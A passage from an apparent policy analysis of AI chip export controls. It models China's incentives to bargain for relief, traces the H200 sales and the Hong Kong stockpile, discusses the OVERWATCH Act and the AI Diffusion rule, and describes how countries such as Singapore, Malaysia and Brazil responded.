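or 333 today and about 123 in four years. Suppose also that relief will either last, with probability p, or end at once. China will accept a concession that costs it C only if

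p × V > C

To make a concession that costs it 100, China must now believe that relief is at least 30% likely to last. In four years, that minimum will rise to 82%. After 4.8 years, even a guarantee that relief will last won't be enough, because relief will be worth less than the concession costs.

In practice, Washington is more likely to withdraw relief after a while than at once. If the chance of withdrawal is a constant h per year, the value of relief today falls to 100 / (0.30 + h). China should then accept the same bargain today if it expects relief to last at least 1.4 years on average, but in four years it should accept only if it expects relief to last nearly 15 years. American policy on AI chips for China has changed about every ten months since October 2022, and a Chinese official who expected that pace to continue would reject the bargain even today.

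The result depends heavily on the assumption that a given amount of compute is worth the same every year. If AI gets better, each chip can do more valuable work, and going without it costs more. Let the value of compute grow at a yearly rate v:

V = 100 × e^((v − 0.25)t) / (0.30 − v)

| Growth in the value of compute (v) | Relief today | Relief in four years | Probability needed today | Probability needed in four years |
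|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 333 | 123 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 500 | 274 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 27% | 3,333 | 3,611 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

When compute gains value faster than substitutes reduce the harm from denial, relief becomes more valuable the longer China waits. The last row exaggerates this effect because it assumes that the growth continues forever, and at 30 per cent or more the formula gives no finite answer. But the value of relief does rise over time, which favours the coalition. If AI becomes enormously useful before China can make enough chips, China will have more reason to bargain in 2029 than in 2026.

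This reversal helps less if the coalition wants concessions about AI itself, because China also gives up more by promising to limit AI development as AI becomes more valuable. If that loss grows at the same rate v, the two effects cancel, and the probability China needs rises 2.7-fold in four years whatever v is. At 10 per cent growth, it rises from 0.20 to 0.54. The coalition should therefore ask early if it wants limits on Chinese AI, but may do better to wait if it wants soybeans or minerals.

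Judging by prices, China's demand for compute was growing faster than its supply of substitutes in 2026. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Beijing caused some of that increase by restricting imports of the same chips.

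### Chips too dangerous to sell

The coalition denies chips both to protect its security and to gain bargaining power, and these aims conflict. If a chip is dangerous in Chinese hands, the coalition should not sell it in return for any ordinary concession, and Beijing has good reason to doubt an offer to do so. If Washington does sell the chip in return for, say, farm purchases, it will have a hard time convincing anyone that the chip was dangerous. Perry World House asks why the Dutch or the Japanese would keep giving up sales for a policy that Washington undermines with its own deals.

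The problem also affects what China would have to concede in return for relief. If China would use the chips mainly to close the gap, its gain from relief would roughly equal the coalition's loss. A deal could then leave both better off only if China's concession helped the coalition more than it hurt China, which is unlikely for most trade concessions.

Concessions about AI safety might be worth trading access to chips for. Suppose China let inspectors confirm that nobody was using a data centre to develop weapons. China might give up little by agreeing to this if it had no such plans, and the inspections would make the chips inside less dangerous to sell. This is the best argument for using chips as a bargaining tool, but it depends on whether inspectors can tell what a data centre is being used for.

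The coalition could also divide chips into those it will never sell and those it might. Chips in the second group have to be better than what Huawei makes, or an offer to sell them is worth nothing, but not so good that selling them gives away the coalition's lead. The H200 fits reasonably well at the moment because it is somewhat more powerful than Huawei's best chip of 2025 but far weaker than the B300, which Washington still refuses to sell. The coalition would have to revise these groups often, because a chip that was worth bargaining over in 2026 may be worth little to China in 2029.

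Governments can trade controls away more easily when the controls are not written into formal rules. Bauerle Danzman of Indiana University, writing for Perry World House, argues that the second Trump administration weakened the offices that write and enforce such rules partly to keep its freedom to negotiate. That freedom also makes the administration's promises less reliable, since it can undo them in the next negotiation.

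### What Washington asked for and what it got

The bargaining record is short, and hardly any of it concerns AI.

| Period | What Washington did | What it asked of China | What China gave | Did the concession concern AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–July 2025 | Stopped H20 sales, then allowed them | Rare-earth magnets, by American officials' account | More exports of magnets | No |
| September–November 2025 | Extended restrictions to half-owned firms, then suspended them | Rare earths, action on fentanyl, farm purchases | Suspended its new mineral controls and promised the rest | No |
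| December 2025–January 2026 | Allowed H200 sales for a 25 per cent fee | Nothing in public | Nothing in public | No |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access days before a summit | Nothing in public | Nothing in return for lifting the rule | No |

The Commerce Department stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and presented the step as a security measure. Nvidia's lobbying helped reverse it in July, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had also included the chips in its deal over rare-earth magnets. China had begun requiring export licences for these magnets in April, in retaliation for American tariffs, and the shortage had briefly closed a Ford factory in Chicago. Washington had also banned sales of chip-design software in late May, then lifted the ban in early July as part of the same exchange.

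Access to American chip technology therefore gave the United States some bargaining power in 2025, because offering it helped to end a shortage that China had created a few weeks earlier. Without that shortage, the administration would have had less reason to offer the H20, so the episode shows Chinese bargaining power at least as much as American.

The next exchange went the same way on a larger scale. In late September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to firms that a listed company owns by half or more. On 9 October China announced worldwide controls on rare earths and related technology. The two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month and agreed on a truce, whose terms the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) sets out. China would:

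- suspend the October controls and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite;
- stop shipping certain fentanyl ingredients to North America;
- buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years;
- end its investigations of American chip companies.

In return, the United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and suspended the ownership rule for a year. That new rule would have closed a real gap in the controls on equipment, and China had responded to it in less than two weeks. The deal left the main American controls on chips and equipment in place and included no Chinese promise about AI.

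Neither side fully trusted the other to keep its word. The White House said the Chinese licences effectively removed every control imposed since 2023. But Financial News (2026) reported that the White House summary of the next summit, in May 2026, contained no specific agreement on rare earths, only a Chinese promise to address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. The summit's firmer results were purchases of farm goods and Boeing aircraft and renewed market access for American beef and poultry, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*.

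China's rare earths lose their bargaining value over time, just as American chips do. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the US Defense Department has bought a large stake in California's Mountain Pass mine and agreed to take its output for ten years. In the model's terms, each government is trying to make the other's threat obsolete, and the one whose rival finds substitutes more slowly will keep its bargaining power longer. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, argues that America cannot escape its dependence quickly or painlessly. He concludes that repeated escalation has caused "collateral damage without creating stable leverage".

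### Six hundred thousand chips in Hong Kong

The H200 approval is the clearest test of what relief is worth to China, because Washington offered a good chip and publicly asked Beijing for nothing in return. It asked Nvidia for a share of the revenue instead. In August 2025 President Trump had wanted 20 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales and settled for 15 per cent. For the H200 he wanted 25 per cent, which the government collects as a tariff when the chips, made by TSMC in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China. The chips probably take this route because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports.

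Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then held back the imports. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries in July as negligible. That month Chinese officials reportedly told several companies that they could buy limited quantities for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for running finished models.

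AsiaOne reported that by early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong and several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that most of the licensed chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

These chips equal about two thirds of Huawei's expected output for 2026. The lag formula suggests that adding them to China's existing domestic compute would shorten China's lag by about a month, which Beijing decided was not worth the dependence on foreign chips.

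Concerns about dependence could explain this choice. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina that earlier offers of H200s were "effectively dead on arrival" because officials disagreed about whether buying them would deepen dependence on the United States. Relief has a similar hidden drawback in the model. If Chinese companies buy American chips, Huawei loses customers, substitutes arrive more slowly, and the next threat to stop sales would do more damage. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies adds in the same collection that buying Nvidia's chips also means relying on Taiwan, which Beijing may find even harder to accept.

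Lutnick made the American offer less attractive by saying in 2025 that the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted" to American technology. Phenomenal World reports that this so angered Chinese officials that they quickly told developers not to buy the H20, and that the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips a few weeks later. Lutnick had more or less announced that relief would lead to more pressure later, so the offer lacked the assurance Schelling described.

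Chinese companies still want American chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. These orders support Jensen Huang's theory of dependence. But a threat to cut off the cards would work only if it swayed the Chinese government, which has already shown that it will let its companies go without enough chips.

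In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the family that includes the H200. It then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November without explaining it or saying whether it was permanent. The sales were about 2 per cent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue that quarter. The American government's share of these sales can't have been much more than $600 million.

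The sales figure seems too low to account for the stockpile. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may have sold many of the chips in earlier quarters or not yet counted them as sales, or Reuters' two sources may have overstated the number.

On either figure, Washington had little to threaten with by November. A supplier gains bargaining power when it sells a lot and can stop, but Beijing had kept its purchases small. A year earlier, the model would have put the value of relief at several times that of a modest concession. It did not account for the possibility that the target would refuse relief even when nothing was asked in return.

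### New controls before the Shenzhen summit

The administration issued its rule on overseas data centres on 16 November, three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. AsiaOne noted that Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level meetings, so the timing could have been a negotiating tactic. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, expected the rule to affect China much more than blacklisting a single company would.

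If the rule was a bargaining tactic, nobody said publicly what China could do to have it lifted. The administration was also divided over the rule's purpose. Trump described the dispute over whether to blacklist Megaspeed as one between a side that wants to be friendly with China and a side that wants "a blowup", and said both views were acceptable. Beijing could hardly tell from this which concession would get the rule lifted. The Nvidia scandal, which broke the week before, explains the timing at least as well as a bargaining motive does.

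Reports of the summit differ on trade. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions talks on about $60 billion of tariff reductions and an agreement to maintain the trade truce, which expires in January. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. Both reports can be true, because the governments had been discussing cuts on $30 billion of goods from each side since May. China made no visible concession in exchange for relief from the new rule. It also did not abandon the truce because of the rule, which suggests that Washington can tighten some controls without an immediate return to the rare-earth crisis of 2025.

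### What brought China to talks about AI

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024. The two governments took up the subject again in 2026, which defenders of denial could claim as a political result. The May summit in Beijing produced no signed agreement on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September the governments held their first formal AI dialogue since President Trump's return to office and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought working groups might keep disputes from escalating. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) noted that the competition over technology remained unresolved.

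Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that AI needs some joint guardrails. The American government added that both believe humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes. Neither side has explained how that would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

None of this required China to give up much. An incident channel does not slow AI training, and Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, while the United States was tightening its controls and offering no relief. Governments will agree to such undemanding steps whenever they see a use for them, so the talks are weak evidence of bargaining power.

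The American side was also not pushing very hard. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails while the dialogue went on. If denial had forced a reluctant Beijing to negotiate, Washington would probably have arrived with demands.

Fear of what the newest models can do is a better explanation. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes AI's place at the top of the September agenda to concern about catastrophic risks. In DigiChina, Lee traces the earlier momentum partly to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April. Chinese officials at first dismissed the model as hype or as a pretext for restricting China's access. Later they worried that American companies would develop powerful cyber tools, keep China from using them, and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics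 exposed.

Denial may have contributed to that worry indirectly by helping to keep China behind for longer. Without the controls, Chinese developers would probably have been a few months closer to the best American models. But they would still have been behind when Mythos appeared, and Anthropic's decision to restrict the model would still have alarmed Beijing.

This partially supports the coalition's theory. A visible American lead does seem to have made China more interested in common rules, as Anthropic predicted. But China was interested because it wanted to protect itself from a danger, not because anyone had offered it chips. Triolo suggests building on that interest. He thinks Washington should at least consider letting China share in defensive uses of such models and helping it secure critical infrastructure. That would also be a kind of relief, and Washington could withdraw access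 to a model much faster than it could recover a shipment of chips.

### The OVERWATCH Act

Congress may soon limit the president's control over this bargaining. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, shortly after Trump approved H200 sales. The bill would treat advanced AI chips somewhat like weapons. The administration would have to notify Congress before licensing exports to China and other adversaries. Congress would then have 30 days to review each sale and could pass a joint resolution to block it.

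The review alone might change little, because the president can veto a joint resolution and Congress then needs two thirds of both chambers to override him. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades and has never blocked a sale that way. But a month of public argument over each licence would make every sale slower and more embarrassing, and companies in China would struggle to plan around chips that might not arrive.

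A ban written into law, like the one on Blackwell sales in the bills now before Congress, would be better for anyone who wants denial in order to keep a lead, because it would be much harder to lift. Nvidia could no longer get it lifted by persuading the president alone, and the Dutch government could be surer that the United States would not allow sales of the chips to China while asking ASML to give up its own sales there.

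It would also weaken the president's position in negotiations over relief. He could promise Xi that he would ask Congress to change the law, but not that Congress would agree. The Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, for example, withheld normal trade relations from communist countries that restricted emigration. Russia allowed free emigration in the early 1990s, but Congress did not exempt Russia from the amendment until 2012. A government that remembers this will put little trust in an American promise of relief.

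Relief that a president grants alone has the opposite weakness, because a later president can withdraw it. President Obama lifted most nuclear-related sanctions on Iran in January 2016 without a congressional vote of approval, and President Trump announced their return in May 2018. In the model, relief lasting a little over two years is enough to secure a modest concession today, but would be far too little in four years' time.

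Congress could avoid some of this by writing the terms of relief into the ban. The law might, for example, allow the sale of a fixed number of chips to China each year while inspectors certify that it is keeping a specified agreement, and restore the ban automatically if the certification lapses. A later president would then need a new law to stop the sales without cause, and Beijing would know what it had to do to get the chips. To draft such a clause, Congress would have to decide which chips are too dangerous to sell on any terms, a choice the administration has so far left open.

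## How excluded countries read the controls

If American law stated the conditions for easing the controls, other governments outside the coalition would also have a better idea of the controls' purpose, which they now have to guess. A country may help enforce the controls if it thinks they keep a dangerous technology from reckless actors, but it will look for ways around them if it thinks they are meant to hold it back.

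### Three meanings of the same refusal

A coalition may refuse to sell chips because it considers the technology dangerous, distrusts the buyer, or wants to keep its lead. The refusal looks the same in each case, so excluded countries have to judge the motive by what else the members do.

| What outsiders can watch | If the technology is dangerous | If members distrust the buyer | If members want to stay on top |
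|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for buying | Safeguards, the same for everyone | Changes in the buyer's conduct and ties | Vague, or revised once met |
| Path to membership | Open to any country with the safeguards | Open once the buyer changes | Closed to possible rivals |
| Members' limits on their own AI | Strict | Few | None that slow them down |

Official statements help little, because a coalition with any of these motives would claim to be acting for everyone's safety. The economist Michael Spence showed in the 1970s that an action is informative only if a less honest sender would find it too expensive to copy. James Fearon later applied the idea to foreign policy. An outsider can combine such evidence with what it already believes:

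odds after = odds before × (chance of the action if the motive is safety / chance if the motive is dominance)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government sees a 20 per cent chance that the coalition cares about safety rather than dominance. The coalition then publishes conditions for entry. A safety-minded coalition would do this 90 per cent of the time and a domineering one 80 per cent, since publishing requires almost no sacrifice, so the government's estimate rises only to 22 per cent. Opening the members' own data centres to foreign inspectors would be stronger evidence. If a safety-minded coalition would do that half the time and a domineering one only 5 per cent of the time, the estimate would rise from 20 to 71 per cent.

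Even a coalition with purely defensive aims may look threatening to the countries it excludes. John Herz called this problem the security dilemma in 1950: one state's precautions make another feel less safe, and the second state's response then alarms the first. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is mildest when everyone can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress is clearly defensive, but a data centre can be used to find security flaws in its owner's power grid one day and in a neighbour's the next, and China can't tell which use to expect from the number of chips inside.

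American conduct has made it hard to believe that the controls are about safety. The United States let China buy the H200 in return for a 25 per cent commission, which it is unlikely to have done if it thought the chip truly dangerous. BIS gave two aims for its November 2026 rule on remote access, protecting sensitive technology and "promoting the global adoption of American technology". An outsider can reasonably read the second as an aim to increase American sales.

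### Beijing's reading

The Chinese government says the controls are meant to preserve American dominance. When the first chip controls appeared in October 2022, its foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony". In March 2023 President Xi spoke of Western "containment, encirclement and suppression". In October 2023, a year before Amodei proposed his entente, China published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposes both "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains.

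Beijing would have reason to say all this even if it didn't believe it. The charge of hegemony justifies spending on Chinese chips and appeals to developing countries. Nor does China oppose export controls in general, as its worldwide restrictions on rare earths in 2025 showed. But its handling of the H200 suggests that the fear is real. A government that was only posturing would have been unlikely to leave about 600,000 good chips in a Hong Kong warehouse while its own companies were short of them.

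Chinese scholars attribute more of the push for controls to companies' interests. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui connect the risk warnings and safety proposals in Amodei's essay to a possible public offering by Anthropic. They see the proposed coalition of democracies as an attempt to repair the company's relations with the Trump administration, which conflicts with its need for customers worldwide. They also argue that mandatory testing would burden small competitors far more than Anthropic, which already does it.

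Yao and Guo also apply a version of the restraint test. Amodei proposed a ban on the *domestic* use of fully autonomous weapons. They write that if he were really concerned with humanity's long-term safety, the ban would logically have to cover every setting, including use against other countries. The objection is reasonable but limited, because Amodei's section on civil liberties is about protecting citizens from their own government, and a country can care about that without disarming.

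Other Chinese scientists take the danger more seriously. In July 2025, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a statement from Shanghai that called for verifiable international red lines on AI behaviour. Some people in China are therefore receptive to the warning that AI is dangerous, but chip controls are a poor way to convey that warning because they leave American developers free to do whatever Chinese developers can't.

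### The AI Diffusion rule

The controls on China did not concern most other governments until January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which sorted every country into one of three groups.

| Group | Countries | What they could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | AI chips without a national limit |
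| Capped | Most others, including Brazil, India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country up to the end of 2027, with exceptions |
| Barred | China, Russia, Iran and others under an American arms embargo, plus Macau | None |

The cap was 790 million points of total processing performance, the combined score of about 50,000 H100s. That many chips could train a typical 2026 Claude model in two months, so any country under the cap could still have built one good model. But the large research clusters, where developers look for new methods, would have stayed in the favoured countries.

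A capped country could get more chips in several ways. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its cap. A company based in a capped country could apply for trusted status and, if it met American security standards, install up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year per buyer did not count towards the cap. A trusted American cloud company could put up to 7 per cent of its AI chips in any one capped country, so one with 2 million H100-equivalents could have installed 140,000 in Poland, nearly three times Poland's cap. The rule therefore limited the chips Poles could own much more tightly than those they could rent.

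The law firm ST&R describes the stated aim as access to the best chips and models for anyone willing to accept safety and security conditions. The rule largely achieved this for companies but not for countries, because it set out no procedure for a capped country to join the eighteen favoured ones.

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy 2024) sets out a serious argument for capping chip exports to friendly countries, made by people who expect very powerful AI soon. A host government has physical access to the data centre, which makes it easier to steal a model. Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015. A host might also seize the whole site if a breakthrough seemed close, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. And if more countries reached the frontier, more of them would be racing, each with a reason to skimp on safety. These concerns are plausible, but they apply much more to Saudi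 Arabia than to Switzerland.

### Four reactions to the caps

**Poland**'s government wanted to know why the country ranked below Spain when it belongs to NATO and buys American tanks. Ten of the eighteen favoured countries were in the EU, and the other 17 EU members were capped. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk. The caps also made little sense inside a single market, because a company in Warsaw could use a data centre in Berlin. They would mainly have moved investment west. Poland has since joined the three Baltic states in bidding for one of the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", which are very large shared data centres.

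**Switzerland** raised the matter with American officials and continued its own public computing work. Its Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, so a second machine of that size would have used a fifth of the Swiss cap. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national computing centre released Apertus, an open model trained on Alps. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, which took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, about one and a half times as many as DeepSeek's R1. Apertus is well behind the frontier, but no foreign company can cut off access to it.

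**India** was buying chips for a national programme. In January 2025 it announced 18,693 processors, mostly H100s, which researchers and start-ups could rent at subsidised prices. The same month, its technology minister said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. The same government had banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps after a deadly border clash in 2020. It was evidently much less worried about running Chinese software on Indian machines than about letting Chinese companies hold Indian data.

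**The Gulf states** had the most to offer, and they bargained. G42, the leading Emirati AI company, had already removed Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese firms before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. These concessions showed that G42 was serious about siding with the United States, and they helped the UAE gain access to chips. In May 2025, according to Reuters, the two countries reached a preliminary agreement on up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. At that maximum, the UAE could import at least ten times as much computing power each year as the old cap allowed over three years. The first licences were much smaller. In November 2025 Washington allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, or about 120,000 H100-equivalents per company, which is still more than twice the original cap for a whole country.

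By then the Commerce Department had decided not to enforce the caps. It announced this on 13 May 2025, 48 hours before most of the rule was due to take effect, according to the research firm Kharon. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from American partners and allies as well as from industry. But the department did not repeal the rule until November 2026, and for eighteen months companies had to decide for themselves how much legal risk to take, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

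The UAE got its chips after it promised huge investments in the United States and received a visit from President Trump. Poland did nothing in particular and was free of the cap on the same day. A government in Warsaw or Abu Dhabi could conclude that a country's place in the American system depended on who was president and what the country could offer him, and only loosely on its safeguards.

### Five countries in November 2026

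The rule of 16 November 2026 named Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand as diversion risks and required licences for advanced chips going there. Singapore is the most awkward case for Washington. It was among the first countries to sign Pax Silica, the American partnership for AI supply chains, in December 2025, yet it faced a licence requirement that Poland did not.

Singapore responded by offering the United States more help. The government said it did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could help American officials check how companies use AI chips there (Tham 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Within two days of the rule, the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted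 access" to American technology (CNA 2026, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*).

Inspections would help the controls look like a safety measure. But the rule's exemption for American companies looks like protectionism to local competitors, whatever the legal reasons for it. A Singaporean data centre with excellent security needs permission that an American one next door doesn't.

Malaysia has more at stake, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Within days of the announcement, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reports that his ministry planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington had explained what it required. Johari then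 complained in parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rule without knowing who was importing the chips, and asked the United States for the names (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). His complaint was fair, because the United States was asking Malaysia to police customers who were known to American suppliers but not to Malaysian officials.

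Malaysia, one of the countries most affected by the November rule, accepted some of the American terms and refused others. In The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim tells parliament that chips American companies make in Malaysia may go only to the United States, but that Malaysia will not stop Chinese or other investors from making chips there for their own markets. The November rule covers chips entering data centres and contains no such condition. Anwar may have meant a separate demand from trade talks, or he may have misunderstood the rule.

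The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that Anwar also wants a common position in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which includes four of the five named countries. He has raised the issue with Singapore and hopes to discuss it with Indonesia's president. He says that tens of thousands of Malaysian jobs could be affected.

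Brazil got less of an explanation than the others. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for not justifying the country's inclusion. It suggests the most likely reason is a data centre project at the port of Pecém for TikTok, which belonged to China's ByteDance when the project began. President Lula's government said it was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA* (2026). If Pecém is the reason, Washington could have said so, and Brazil would have known what to negotiate about. All five countries can still send comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

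### What Washington and Beijing offer

The United States can offer countries more than licences. Pax Silica began in December 2025 with a few countries important to the chip supply chain, including Japan, South Korea, Israel and Britain. Qatar, the UAE and India joined early in 2026. India was initially left out, so an excluded country can join later, at least if it is large and Washington wants it on its side. In July 2025, President Trump also ordered an export programme that bundles chips, models, software and security into packages, with help from American government lenders.

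Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that 35 countries signed a "Declaration on AI Opportunity" in June 2026 as part of Pax Silica. Signing is weak evidence of loyalty to the United States, because governments give up nothing by signing and many support both sides' initiatives. In March 2024, more than 120 countries co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the United Nations, and that July more than 140 co-sponsored a Chinese one.

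The declaration also came at a bad moment, days after the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its newest models. According to scholars at Fudan University, the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company had to disable the models worldwide because it couldn't separate its users by nationality. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, called the wish for home-grown AI "backward and counterproductive". Foreign officials who had just lost access to the models might have found that hard to accept. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister who was in Washington for the event, told Axios that his country wanted to gain "strategic autonomy" by working with trusted partners.

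China's offer is harder to take back. Its companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and a downloaded model keeps working whatever Beijing or Washington decides. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese plans since 2015 have linked openness to more developers, common standards and less dependence on foreign technology. Xi called for open-source development at the World AI Conference in 2026. But China could stop publishing new models, and a country that built its services on the old ones would gradually fall behind.

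In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. That warning would have seemed largely accurate to countries under an American cap or licence requirement.

Hardware is the weak part of the Chinese offer. On 13 May 2025, the day it rescinded the Diffusion rule, the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law and lead to prison, according to ST&R. Six days later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project with 3,000 Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the statement the next day. Even if the chips had been 910Cs, Huawei's best at the time, they would have matched only about 2,400 H100s.

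### American chips, Chinese models

What governments and companies have done with their money and computers is more revealing than what they have signed.

| Country | With the United States | With China |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Licences for Blackwell chips; joined Pax Silica | K2 Think, a reasoning model from Abu Dhabi, builds on Alibaba's Qwen |
| Saudi Arabia | Licences for Blackwell chips | Investment in the developer Zhipu; the oil company Aramco runs DeepSeek |
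| India | Thousands of H100s for a national programme; joined Pax Silica | Plan to host DeepSeek on Indian servers |
| Singapore | Founding signatory of Pax Silica; help with chip inspections | The national language-model project moved from Meta's Llama to Qwen |
| Malaysia | Data centres for American companies; compliance with the November rule | Open to Chinese chipmakers; Huawei project announced and disowned |

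These countries mostly get their chips from the United States and are happy to use Chinese models. For example, Winter-Levy reported in 2024 that Saudi Arabia, facing American limits on chips, was forming more joint ventures with Chinese firms and had invested $400 million in Zhipu. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, makes GLM-5.3, the best open model of autumn 2026.

Figures on model use support this picture. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models made up 17 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for open models, in the year to August 2025, and American models 16 per cent. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 43 per cent of the chatbot market in Russia and 56 per cent in Belarus, and that Africans used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Some of this use is unrelated to how countries read the controls,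 since DeepSeek is free and American companies don't serve Russia.

Public records may understate the use of Chinese models. Jin and colleagues found that American patents almost never mention them, although researchers at American companies openly report using them in papers. Lawyers seem to prefer not to disclose their use, and companies in countries that depend on American licences have the same reason not to disclose it.

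Former American officials worry that Washington is pushing other countries toward Chinese AI. Saif Khan, who advised the Commerce Secretary under Biden, told Axios that after the order against Anthropic much of the world would probably prefer Chinese open models "at least on the margin". Emily Weinstein, another former Commerce official, fears that countries will end up with a whole system of Chinese AI infrastructure that doesn't work with American technology. That would be a loss for the coalition. But a Qwen model running on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi still depends on American hardware, and the UAE can replace the model much more easily than the chips.

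Some middle powers would rather depend on neither side. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint project. Its co-authors include Bengio and a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government. The paper argues that a country without its own frontier AI must either depend on American or Chinese systems, which their owners can restrict, or do without and be weaker. Together these countries have more to work with than it seems, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

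The difficulty is computing power. The *Blueprint* puts the EU's share of the world's AI compute at 5 per cent and expects the hardware for a leading cluster to cost $20.6 billion by 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. Kaplan's disclosure about Claude's training suggests that a single good model would cost less than that. Germany's public supercomputer Jupiter, which has about 24,000 processors of the H100's generation, could in principle train a typical 2026 Claude model in four months if scientists used it for nothing else. The EU's five planned gigafactories would have at least 100,000 AI chips each. Keeping pace with the frontier would take far more computing power because of all the experiments it requires.

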